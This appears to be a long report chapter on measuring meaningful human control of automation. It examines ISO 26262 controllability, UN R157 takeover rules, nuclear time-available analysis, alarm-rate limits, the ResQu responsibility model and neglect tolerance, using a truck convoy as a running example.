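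The check has a precedent in psychology. When differences between people are hard to assess otherwise, Cronbach and Meehl recommend experiments that change the attribute itself. They cite Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He concluded that the maze was the better measure of planning ability. The check also comes close to what Borsboom and colleagues ask for, since it tests whether a change in control causes a change in the score.

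Suppose, for example, that the inspector disconnects Operator A's stop button without telling her. She still presses it for nine faulty lane changes and one sound one, so an intervention rate based on her presses stays at 10 percent and her d′ stays at 3.6. Both metrics fail because they don't change even though all 100 lane changes now go ahead. If the inspector instead counts the lane changes that the operator prevents, her hit rate drops from 90 percent to zero.

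Next, the inspector reconnects the button and hides the camera pictures. If A needs the pictures, she can only guess, and her d′ falls towards 0. Her intervention rate may not change, since she can press the button as often as before. So d′ calculated from button presses depends on what she knows but not on whether she has any influence. A company could use it as a measure of epistemic access, provided it checks the button separately.

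If A still catches nine faults without the pictures, she is relying on something else. She may have noticed, for instance, that the inspector plants a fault every ten minutes.

The operator's beliefs also matter. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to the crash, than those who had one. Operators' reports can evidently respond to a loss of choice. But an operator who doesn't know that her button doesn't work has no reason to report a loss, so the inspector should run the check both with and without telling her.

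A total score can pass the check too easily. Suppose a metric averages the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, and a driver scores 90 on each. When the inspector disconnects her controls, her score for causal power drops to 0 and her average to 67.5, which is still higher than the average of a driver with working controls who scores 60 on every condition. A stricter check would require the total to fall to the level of nominal control, which an average can't do unless the other three scores also fall sharply.

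The inspector would have to run the test in a simulator or on a closed track. Enough faults must occur for the override to matter, and each operator should use both the intact and the disconnected system, in random order. The test should also include sham trials, in which a technician opens the panel but changes nothing. If the score falls in those trials too, the interruption itself is affecting it.

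Passing the check would not make a metric valid. In a simulator full of faults, the number of collisions would probably rise when the override stops working, but on a real motorway the number also depends heavily on traffic and weather. A driver's self-control is harder to disable than an override button, but the inspector could compare the same driver at the start and end of a shift.

Engineers who set the gaps between the trucks months in advance have no override that the company could disconnect. The company could instead withhold the wet-road braking data from one of two similar teams, have both choose a setting in a simulation, and check whether the uninformed team scores lower on the metric.

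## Metrics that road transport, nuclear power and process control already use

Several industries have long measured something close to human control, usually under other names. Carmakers estimate how many drivers can cope with a fault, nuclear operators time their crews in simulators, and refineries count alarms. Regulators and customers already accept these metrics, so the haulage company could use them for its convoy more easily than it could develop its own metric and spend years validating it.

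### Controllability in ISO 26262

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, known as ISO 26262, is the international standard for safety-related electronics in series-production road vehicles. Engineers who follow it list the dangerous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one on three scales. *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones). *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and expresses how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. *Controllability* is the likelihood that the people involved can avoid the harm. An annex to the standard attaches percentages to its classes:

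| Class | Description | People who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99 percent or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90 percent or more, but less than 99 |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90 percent |

The three ratings together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the electronics. When all three ratings are 1 or above, the level in the standard's table depends only on their sum. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

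If a fault makes the convoy's second truck brake too late on a motorway, people could die (S3). The convoy spends most of its time on motorways (E4). If fewer than 90 percent of drivers could prevent a collision, the event is C3 and the total is 10, so the braking electronics need ASIL D. The electronics need ASIL C if 95 percent of drivers could prevent it, and ASIL B if 99 percent could.

The standard requires less of the machine when people are better able to cope with its failures. A manufacturer therefore saves money by rating controllability generously, and if the rating is too high, the driver has to compensate for electronics built to too low a safety level.

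The boundaries are conventions. At most one person in ten fails in C2 and at most one in a hundred in C1, but no experiment shows that control begins at 90 percent. Engineers also find it hard to place a given fault on the scale. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), which deals with electric motors built into a car's wheels, identifies quantifying controllability as a particular difficulty.

Controllability also differs from the driver's control in three ways. It counts everyone who can avoid the harm, so a motorist behind the convoy who swerves in time improves the rating. It applies only to malfunctions, because functional safety concerns hazards that malfunctioning electronics cause, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. If the convoy loses the lane markings in snow while every component works as designed, the hazard falls under a companion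 standard, ISO 21448. Controllability also counts a driver who brakes by reflex as much as one who understood what had failed.

### How many drivers a trial needs

A manufacturer that wants evidence for a rating can stage the fault in front of a group of drivers and see whether they avoid harm. The size of the group matters a great deal. If a share *p* of all drivers can cope, the probability that *n* randomly chosen drivers all cope is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true share is at least *p*, the manufacturer needs a group so large that a population at exactly *p* would produce a perfect result no more than 5 percent of the time:

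pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p

| Share of drivers to demonstrate | ln 0.05 / ln p | Participants needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent | 18.4 | 19 |
| 90 percent | 28.4 | 29 |
| 99 percent | 298.1 | 299 |

Carmakers usually test fewer people than the last two rows require. The European project RESPONSE wrote a voluntary *Code of Practice* for driver assistance systems, which aims at systems that drivers can fully control. Its rule of thumb is 20 valid results per scenario. If all 20 drivers pass, the manufacturer can claim with 95 percent confidence that about 86 percent of drivers would pass.

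The annex to ISO 26262 accepts such a trial of 20 participants as evidence for class C2, even though C2 requires that at least 90 percent of drivers can control the system. Supporting that figure would take nine more participants. A system that only 89 percent of drivers can control belongs in C3, but it would pass a trial of 20 about one time in ten.

The test can also be unfair to manufacturers. A system that 95 percent of drivers can control clearly deserves C2, yet all 20 participants would succeed in only 36 percent of trials. Larger trials that tolerate a few failures are fairer to both sides. The result still supports the claim that 90 percent of drivers can control the system if one of 46 participants fails, or two of 61.

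For C1, the manufacturer would need 299 drivers with no failures, or 473 with one. According to the annex, this may not be feasible. A claim that 99 percent of drivers can cope will therefore usually depend on engineering judgement, even though this claim lowers the demands on the electronics the most.

The haulage company's rule requires 57 of 60 drivers, or 95 percent of those in the trial, to respond correctly. By the same arithmetic, that result shows with 95 percent confidence only that at least about 88 percent of all the company's drivers would respond correctly. To claim 90 percent, the company would need 59 of the 60 drivers to respond correctly.

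All of these figures depend on the participants being a random sample and behaving as they would on the road. Volunteers at a test track expect something to happen, which probably makes them react faster, and no increase in sample size can correct for this. A later European code for automated driving, EUCAR's *Code of Practice* (2022), has a chapter on controllability and customer trials, and others on driver monitoring and variation among users.

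### Ten seconds to take over

With automated lane keeping, the driver's task is to be ready to take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars, vans, trucks and buses that drive themselves within a lane on roads that are closed to pedestrians and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited speed to 60 kilometres per hour. The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 kilometres per hour and lets suitably equipped cars and vans make routine lane changes.

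An automated driving system does the driving while it is active. Under the UN rules for assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, only such a system, not ordinary driver assistance, may permit the driver to disengage from the driving task. But the driver must still be available to take over when the car issues a *transition demand*, a signal to resume driving.

The regulation's basic requirement is that she gets "sufficient time" for a safe transition, and it has no number attached. More exact rules surround it:

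- If the car knows of an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if she does nothing. For something unexpected, such as roadworks, the demand must come as soon as the car detects it.
- The car must make the demand more insistent after four seconds at the latest.
- If she still does not take over, the car brings itself to a stop, but it may not begin doing so until at least ten seconds after the demand. After a severe failure it may begin at once.

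At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at the normal limit of 4 metres per second squared, it needs another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop.

The ten-second requirement applies to the car, so a driver who takes twelve seconds does not violate it. No authority tests whether a given share of drivers can respond within ten seconds, and the paragraph that sets the figure gives no reason for it. The figure serves as a minimum, while the actual requirement remains "sufficient time".

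The car also has to check on the driver. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, it must issue a transition demand. To count as available, she must also have met at least two criteria within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, moving her head or body deliberately, or using the driver's own controls. If she has met fewer than two, the car warns her, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand. The manufacturer has to justify its choice of criteria with documented evidence, which an independent technical service assesses.

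If the driver falls asleep just after she last satisfied the criteria, the car may take 30 seconds to classify her as unavailable, warn her for 15 seconds and wait another 10 before it begins to stop. At top speed, it travels almost two kilometres in those 55 seconds. The software is driving throughout, so the delay need not be dangerous, but the person who is supposed to be ready to take over may be asleep the whole time.

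These thresholds have so far remained in place through repeated amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), the responsible UN working party approved two further changes in September 2026, for a vote in March 2027. One concerns vehicles that use the system in several countries, and the other concerns the manufacturer's safety management.

### Whether an available driver is ready

A driver watching a film can satisfy two criteria by blinking and shifting in her seat, without knowing anything about the road. The checks can establish that she is present and probably awake. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they provide some evidence of her self-control but almost none of her epistemic access.

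Simulator experiments suggest that the difference matters. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people drive an automated car at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over when nothing urgent was happening. They took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and some of the slower drivers were probably in no hurry. Still, if the car had started braking ten seconds after the request, some of them would not yet have taken over.

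Drivers may also not have full control as soon as they take the wheel. *Transition to manual* (2014), by Merat and colleagues, found that drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, compared attentive drivers with others who had been reading, writing or watching a video. The distracted drivers put their hands back on the wheel about as quickly as the attentive ones, but those who had been reading or watching strayed 8 or 9 centimetres further from the middle of the lane.

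Nine centimetres is a small distance, and none of these experiments tested the regulation's own availability checks. But they do show that the moment when the driver takes the wheel, though the easiest thing to time, is a poor guide to how well she then drives. A metric based on the driver's hands and eyes would probably fail the check of hiding information from the operator, because a driver whose windscreen was covered would still blink, sit upright and grip the wheel on demand.

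Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Automated Vehicles*, raise the more basic question of whether it is reasonable to expect a "passenger" to take the wheel at any given moment. As in Calvert's later framework, they count designers, regulators and traffic managers among the people in control, so a regulation that checks only the person in the seat covers just one of many people in control, and perhaps the least reliable.

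### Time available and time required

Nuclear engineers can justify their time limits better than carmakers can, because the limits come from physics. If a pump fails, they can calculate how long the water in a tank will last. The crew has that long to start another pump.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* (2007) compares the time a crew needs with the time available. It covers plants where a fire may disable the automatic equipment. A manual action is *feasible* if the crew can complete it in the time available. The time needed includes noticing the problem, diagnosing it, fetching tools, walking to the right panel, doing the work and confirming that it succeeded. The action is *reliable* only if there is also spare time, because crews differ and a demonstration cannot reproduce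 smoke, fear or a jammed door. Experts the NRC consulted favoured allowing about twice the time the crew needs.

In an invented example, the tank lasts 40 minutes, and in a walk-through the crew takes 3 minutes to notice the loss of the pump, 8 to diagnose it, 5 to reach the panel and 4 to start the spare. The total is 20 minutes, half the time available. Real crews will vary, and a few will take much longer. If their times follow a log-normal curve, the lopsided shape that task times often have, with a median of 20 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the natural-log scale, about 4 percent of crews would run out of time. With a median of 30 minutes, the typical crew would still finish 10 minutes early, but about 24 percent would be too late. A median below the limit is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the margin is large.

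German designers instead automate the plant's protection so that nobody has to intervene in the first 30 minutes of an accident. They then have to answer a question about equipment rather than a harder one about people. The haulage company could do something similar. If the software could hold the convoy in a safe state for a minute after any radar failure, it would matter much less whether a driver responds in three seconds or six.

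The comparison also suits the convoy because the trial with sixty drivers could supply the time required. The company could divide the calculated time for which the gaps stay safe by that figure. It would then have a ratio instead of just a four-second limit, and could raise that ratio by widening the gaps or improving the display.

Comparing time available with time required does not test whether the crew's diagnosis is right. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. By any sensible calculation, the crew had ample time to close a second valve behind it. But an indicator light led them to believe that the first valve had shut, and they cut back the emergency cooling because they thought the system held too much water.

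### Full-scale tests of control rooms

Partly because of that accident, the NRC now looks at the control room as a whole. Its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) describes *integrated system validation*, in which real operating crews handle simulated accidents in a full-scale replica of the control room. This method comes closest to what an inspector of human control would want, because it tests the people, displays, procedures and simulated plant together.

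Observers record whether the plant stays within its limits, how long the crew takes to do important tasks and what errors the crew makes. They also assess the crew's workload and awareness of the situation. The plant's owner decides beforehand which of these measures determine whether the design passes, and uses the others to find out why something went wrong.

Some of the thresholds come from engineering requirements, such as a pressure that must not exceed a limit. Others come from comparison with an earlier control room, norms based on other systems, or expert judgement. Workload and awareness have no physical limit, so the reviewers have to rely on comparison and judgement, as aircraft manufacturers do under the rule on minimum flight crew.

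The small number of crews is a serious weakness, since a single plant employs only a handful. If six crews take part and all six succeed, the formula for controllability trials gives 95 percent confidence only that at least about 61 percent of crews would succeed, which is too low for a nuclear reactor. Reviewers therefore have to rely on other evidence for the design. They look at many scenarios, check whether measures that ought to agree do so, and ask how close each crew came to failing. A crew that finishes with 20 minutes to spare is stronger evidence than one that finishes with 20 seconds, although each counts as one success.

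This is a reason to keep the measurements behind each pass. If the haulage company records only that 58 drivers responded correctly, it can't distinguish a driver who identified the failed truck after one second from one who took 3.9 seconds. With the times from all sixty drivers, it could estimate much better how its other drivers would do.

Validation of this kind also depends on the scenarios. Crews know that something will go wrong during the session, and scenario writers can only include accidents they have thought of. The writers also usually know the right response, because it is in the plant's emergency procedures. If a crew has a good reason to depart from those procedures, the observers have the same problem as the inspector whose list of suitable actions omits the one the driver chose.

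### Alarm limits

Operators in refineries and on oil platforms may face dozens of developing problems at once, so engineers measure whether the control system leaves operators enough attention for each one. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes, or one every two to three seconds.

EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems by a British association of industrial companies, gives benchmarks for the average rate that one operator receives in steady operation:

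| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one per minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely acceptable |

After a major upset, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, and more than a hundred are definitely too many. These thresholds are based mostly on industrial experience, including a survey of British control rooms that Bransby and Jenkinson published in 1998. Verbal grades such as "manageable" suit this evidence because nobody can identify the exact number of alarms at which an operator loses control.

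Alarm rates are easy to collect because the control system already records every alarm, but plants still exceed the limits. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites a review of 30 percent of North Sea control rooms that found persistent problems with alarms. The Norwegian regulator audited installations in 2021 and 2022 and criticized all but one. A usable metric with a published threshold has evidently not been enough to solve these problems.

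The alarm rate measures the demand on the operator, not how much control she has. A plant can meet the limit by switching off alarms, including some that she needs. Johnsen and Park cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, as an accident with too many alarms and too much work. But the US Chemical Safety Board also found that an alarm for a dangerously high liquid level had failed to sound. That failure slightly lowered the alarm rate, so the metric would count it as less demand on the operators.

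### Where the ten minutes come from

Johnsen and Park also write that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. This is much longer than the ten seconds for lane keeping, and people who want a general time limit for human control may be tempted to adopt the ten-minute figure.

The ten-minute figure should be treated with caution because it doesn't come from timing operators in an experiment. Johnsen and Park divided 60 minutes by six, the number of high-priority alarms an operator can handle in an hour according to EEMUA 191. This assumes that the operator does nothing else. If each alarm took ten minutes, six an hour would fill her whole shift, and a backlog would build up because alarms tend to arrive in clusters. A manageable limit must leave some slack, so the average alarm has to take less than ten minutes, though a crisis may take more.

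Their other cases point to shorter times. In 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost all engine power after hitting a flock of birds, and its pilots landed on the Hudson River. According to Johnsen and Park, the pilots spent two minutes of the glide, which lasted about three and a half, deciding what to do. Johnsen and Park treat this as an exceptional minimum because the pilots were very experienced and had an excellent cockpit. Radar aids for avoiding ship collisions need one to three minutes just to identify a problem, and Johnsen and Park would not expect a person to be quicker in unstructured surroundings.

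They exempt driving, which they consider more structured, and this partly explains the factor of sixty between the two limits. A driver who takes over on a motorway mostly has to do something she has practised for years, while an operator in a crisis first has to work out what is happening. A convoy driver has to do both. Braking for a stopped car is routine, but she also has to diagnose why the second and third trucks report different values for the distance between them. At 80 kilometres per hour, the convoy would cover more than 13 kilometres in ten minutes. If the diagnosis takes even one minute, the software has to keep the trucks safe in the meantime.

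The most useful part of their proposal may be the recommendation that companies assess the time people need for unexpected situations, typically two to ten minutes, and that nobody blame operators who had less than three to ten minutes to understand a new one. The range is too rough to measure how fast people think, but a limit on blame only has to identify cases where holding the operator responsible would be plainly unfair. The other metrics don't address this question of responsibility, which is part of meaningful human control.

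### A hazard, an action and a time limit

For all their differences, these metrics have the same three ingredients:

| Metric | Hazard | Action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | One malfunction in one driving situation | Braking, steering or whatever else avoids harm | The moment of the collision |
| Lane-keeping takeover | An event that the system cannot handle | Resuming driving | At least ten seconds before the car begins to stop |
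| Nuclear manual action | An accident that engineers have analysed | The steps in the procedure | A calculation from the plant's physics |
| Alarm limits | The condition behind each alarm | The response that the designers planned | The time until the condition gets worse |

A tester uses the hazard to stage the event, the action to score the response, and the time limit to separate success from failure. Much of what people want from human control lacks at least one of these three.

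A recruiter who oversees software that ranks job applicants would get no alarm if it were unfair to older applicants. Each ranking could look reasonable on its own, and the pattern would appear only over hundreds of decisions. People could disagree about whether she should change one ranking, report the pattern or stop using the software. There is also no point at which it becomes too late to act, though the number of people who did not get an interview keeps growing. Her company could record how many seconds she spends on each applicant, but it would have no basis for setting a threshold.

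The convoy has such cases too. When the driver wants to open a gap for an ambulance, nothing has malfunctioned, so controllability does not apply. The engineers who choose the gap setting have months to decide, but doubling that time would not help them if nobody has told them about wet roads.

A tester could supply what is missing by planting an unfair ranking, deciding the correct response beforehand and allowing an afternoon to find the ranking. But the score would cover only undisputed kinds of unfairness.

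Vehicle regulators have met the same problem as automation takes over more of the driving, because takeover time can't be measured in a car with no driver's controls. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, monitor their vehicles on the road and show that the automation drives at least as well as a competent human. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft rules by the law firm Sidley, the regulators chose a safety case over a single performance metric.

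On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified governments of a matching regulation, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to remove lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from the scope of the old one.

People still have a role in these vehicles, though. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA, refers to a "fallback user" and warns against underestimating the demands on people expected to supervise. Comparing the software with a competent human driver measures how well it drives, but cannot show whether the fallback user will know what to do when needed.

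## Metrics calculated from a model of the person and the system

A designer can calculate how much difference an operator would make without running trials on a test track or in a simulator, which require a working system, willing operators and an event with a known correct response. To do this, the designer estimates how accurate the software and the operator will be and chooses which of them makes the final decision. The most developed proposal is the Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, from two industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University. Another, *neglect tolerance*, comes from robotics and measures how long a machine can safely run unattended.

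### The premise and inputs of ResQu

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, assume that meaningful human control requires a person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. They distinguish *causal responsibility*, a person's actual contribution to the outcome, from *role responsibility*, which covers the duties the person must answer for. For example, a haulage company can make a driver answerable for safe gaps between its trucks even if software sets nearly all of them. The driver then has role responsibility for the gaps but little causal responsibility.

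The premise gives only a necessary condition for control. If it is right, a driver who contributes nothing lacks control, but one who contributes a great deal may still lack it for some other reason.

To calculate the contribution, a modeller has to describe:

- the situations that can arise, how often each occurs, and what there is to observe in each;
- what the machine and the person each observe;
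- how likely each of them then considers each situation, and whether either can see the other's conclusions;
- which action each selects, which in the person's case depends on the costs and benefits she attaches to the possible results;
- how the system combines the two selections into the action that it carries out, which Douer and Meyer call *Z*.

### Entropy and the formula

The formula uses *entropy*, a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory of how uncertain someone is about a result before learning it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess and has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. For a result *X* whose possible values have probabilities *p*(*x*), the entropy is

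H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*Conditional entropy*, written H(Z | Y), is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains, on average, for someone who already knows *Y*. Douer and Meyer define the human share of responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's observations, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. If an outsider who sees all of these data can always predict what the system will do, the operator has added nothing and the share is 0. If the data don't help her predict it at all, the share is 1. Douer and Meyer assume that the system adds no random noise, so they attribute to the operator everything that the machine's data leave unexplained.

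When the machine only gives a recommendation, *Y*, and the operator's choice, *X*, is final, the formula for the share simplifies to H(X | Y) / H(X).

### A worked case

Suppose an aid recommends "act" half the time and "do not act" the other half, and the operator decides. Her share depends on how she treats the recommendations:

| Operator | Uncertainty about her choice, in bits | Uncertainty left once the recommendation is known | Human share |
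|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Departs from it at random in 10 percent of cases | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.47 is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, the entropy in bits of a choice with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. An operator who departs from one recommendation in ten gets almost half of the responsibility, so the share isn't proportional to the number of departures.

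The model's best result is that an obedient operator scores 0. This score fits the operator at the "fire" button, even though a rule that only requires a human in the loop would accept that operator.

The operator who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, although she has no reason for any of her choices. She has influence, but she doesn't make the informed choices that the Berlin workshop's definition requires. The share therefore has poor content validity as a measure of control, because it leaves out what the operator knows.

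An operator who always does the opposite of what the aid recommends scores 0, even though she reverses every decision. Anyone who knows her habit can predict each action from the recommendation, and the formula counts only what can't be predicted this way. If a commander refuses every attack the aid proposes, the formula has no defined value, although her refusals may be the clearest exercise of control in the whole system. Her choice never varies, so both entropies are zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

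The share is also an average over all decisions, so rare interventions raise it only slightly. An operator who departs from one recommendation in a thousand gets a share of about 0.01, even if that departure prevents a massacre. Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe actor would rarely intervene, and so would also get a low share, if the machine rarely failed.

### What the model assumes about the operator

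Douer and Meyer apply the model to an autonomous weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or a non-target. The operator sees the classification, has some information of her own, and decides whether to attack. They describe the accuracy of the operator and the weapon with d′, the sensitivity measure from signal detection theory. They assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the weapon is, values each outcome as its designers do, and has information independent of the weapon's.

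Under these assumptions, the coin toss cannot occur with a useful aid. An operator who could barely tell a target from a bystander would follow a machine that could tell them apart, and her calculated share would be close to zero. Douer and Meyer prove that the share rises with the operator's sensitivity and falls with the machine's. In their numerical example, the share is below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator and close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive.

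If the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, the operator's share depends on how accurate they are. It is 40 to 60 percent when both are accurate, because she gives similar weight to her own information and the machine's. It is 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, because a poor recommendation gives her little reason to change her mind. Even a rational operator can therefore have a large share when her own information is poor.

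The operator's share also depends on how much her values differ from the designers'. If the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share is below 10 percent when the two have similar evidence thresholds for calling something a target, but it rises to 40 or 50 percent when their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten. For example, an operator who is much more worried than the designers about killing civilians has good reason to disregard some of the machine's recommendations, even though it is better at identifying targets.

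These assumptions apply only to the calculated share. Douer and Meyer point out that the general formula doesn't require a rational operator, so an inspector could also apply it to a log of real decisions. Such a log may include people who guess, and guessing would raise their share. The inspector would need separate evidence, such as d′, that the departures from the recommendations made sense.

The full formula passes one of the validity checks. If the inspector secretly disconnects the operator's override, the machine alone determines *Z* and the operator's share falls to 0. The inspector must use the full formula for this check, because the shorter one is based on the operator's choice and its result would not change. It is harder to pass the check in which the inspector hides the operator's information. A rational operator would then rely on the aid and her share would fall, but one who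 started guessing might get a higher share than before.

A regulator could not sensibly set a minimum share either, because the easiest way for a manufacturer to raise the share would be to make the aid worse. Douer and Meyer offer the measure as an additional tool for comparing designs. They warn that keeping people in the loop of a far superior machine may satisfy a regulation without giving them any real influence on what it does.

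### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

Since real operators aren't perfectly rational, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments. Students played quality inspectors in a factory and judged whether each item, a rectangle on a screen, was intact or defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. An automated aid showed its verdict as a red or green square, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

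In one experiment, 60 students each judged 100 items with a weak aid that was right 69 percent of the time and 100 with a strong aid that was right 87 percent of the time. The first 50 items with each aid were for practice. Douer and Meyer controlled how well the students could judge without an aid by changing how much the heights overlapped. Half the students had a d′ of 1, the same as the weak aid, and half had a d′ of 2.3, the same as the strong aid.

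The other experiment paired 30 students, who had a d′ of 1, with two strong aids. One aid weighted the two kinds of error according to the students' payoffs. The other was overcautious and flagged 99.6 percent of the defective items, but also 65 percent of the intact ones.

For each combination, Douer and Meyer compared the share the model predicts for a rational person with the share they calculated from the students' actual decisions. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the aid and whether it had contributed much, and turned the answers into a 1-to-7 score for felt responsibility.

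| Student | Aid | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The calculated and observed shares have a correlation of 0.98 across the six rows, but the correlation would be just as high if every observed share were 30 points above the prediction. When weak students used a strong aid, the prediction was more than 30 points too low, and the same error appeared in the second experiment.

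Douer and Meyer attribute the difference to overconfidence. The weak students gave their own judgement too much weight. With the strong aid they reached a d′ of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to follow the aid every time.

According to the model's equations, the larger share came with more mistakes. A rational student in this position would overrule the strong aid on about 1.5 percent of the items. The students' average thresholds imply that they overruled it on about 10 percent, and that roughly six in ten of those decisions were mistakes. An inspector who ranked people by their observed share would therefore have rated these students above someone who used the aid perfectly.

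The match between the calculated and observed shares is evidence that the model can predict roughly how much people will depart from an aid's advice. It is much weaker evidence that the share measures control, because both figures come from the same formula. Felt responsibility is a more independent comparison, and it correlated at 0.94 with the observed share. But the questions were mainly about reliance on the aid, and the students' opinion of the aid's ability explained more of their answers than their actual contribution did.

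The experiments were also far simpler than a night in a convoy. The students were mostly young engineers who got immediate feedback, and nothing depended on how quickly they decided. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) also applied the model, as a proof of concept with simple automation and one type of failure.

The formula assumes that the underlying probabilities stay constant, so applying the model to drivers would require a long record of decisions under stable conditions. But a driver's probabilities change between the first hour and the ninth. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at different times to see whether it stabilizes.

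### Judging a single decision

An average share is of little use to a court judging one decision. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) discusses the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion through a trader's unauthorised deals in 2011. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk system, and its chief executive resigned. Whether the resignation was fair depends partly on how often such warnings are false.

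They propose two measures for such cases. One is the person's share in forming the belief she acted on. To calculate this share, an investigator works out how likely each situation was given the machine's information alone, the person's information alone, and both together. The share is 0 if the combined probabilities equal the machine's, and 1 if they equal the person's. For example, if a driver can see nothing through the fog and the display indicates a 90 percent chance that a radar has failed, she should believe the display, and her share in that belief is 0.

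The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew. The investigator calculates the expected utility *U* of each possible action, which is the average value of its results weighted by their probabilities, and compares her action with the best one:

reasonableness = e^(U(chosen) − U(best))

Suppose a needless emergency stop has a utility of −1, ignoring a real fault has a utility of −20, and the right response has a utility of 0. If 2 percent of alarms are real, stopping has an expected utility of −0.98 and ignoring the alarm −0.4. A driver who ignores it therefore gets the top score of 1, even if this alarm turns out to be real. If 20 percent of alarms are real, the expected utility is −0.8 for stopping and −4 for ignoring the alarm, and ignoring it scores only about 0.04.

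This measure would help to identify the driver who tosses a coin to decide whether to stop. If 20 percent of alarms are real, she would score 1 when the toss led her to stop and 0.04 when it didn't, or about 0.52 on average. A driver who always stopped would score 1.

The investigator still has to know the probabilities and agree on the costs. The score also depends on the scale of the costs. Halving them all leaves the order of the actions unchanged but raises the score for ignoring the alarm from 0.04 to 0.20. The parties would need to settle the scale before an accident, because afterwards each would prefer the one that suits its case.

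### Neglect tolerance

Both versions of ResQu leave out time, which is central to another metric, neglect tolerance. This is how long a system can go without attention before its performance falls below an agreed level. It is high for a robot vacuum cleaner in an empty room and low for a robot crossing a rubble field. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, used neglect tolerance in 2003 to work out how many robots one person can run.

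Suppose performance is the probability that a machine handles the next situation correctly. It is 0.99 when the operator has just checked the machine, decays exponentially with a time constant of 100 minutes, and must stay above 0.95. The limit is reached when

0.99 × e^(−t/100) = 0.95

t = 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.95) ≈ 4.1 minutes

The operator therefore has to return to the machine about every 4 minutes. If each check takes one minute and switching between machines takes no time, she can look after about five such machines in rotation.

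The result is sensitive to its inputs. The limit falls to about 2 minutes if performance starts at 0.97 instead of 0.99, and rises to about 9.5 minutes if the company accepts 0.90 instead of 0.95. An engineer can measure the starting level and the decay by leaving the machine alone in repeated trials, but somebody has to choose the acceptable level.

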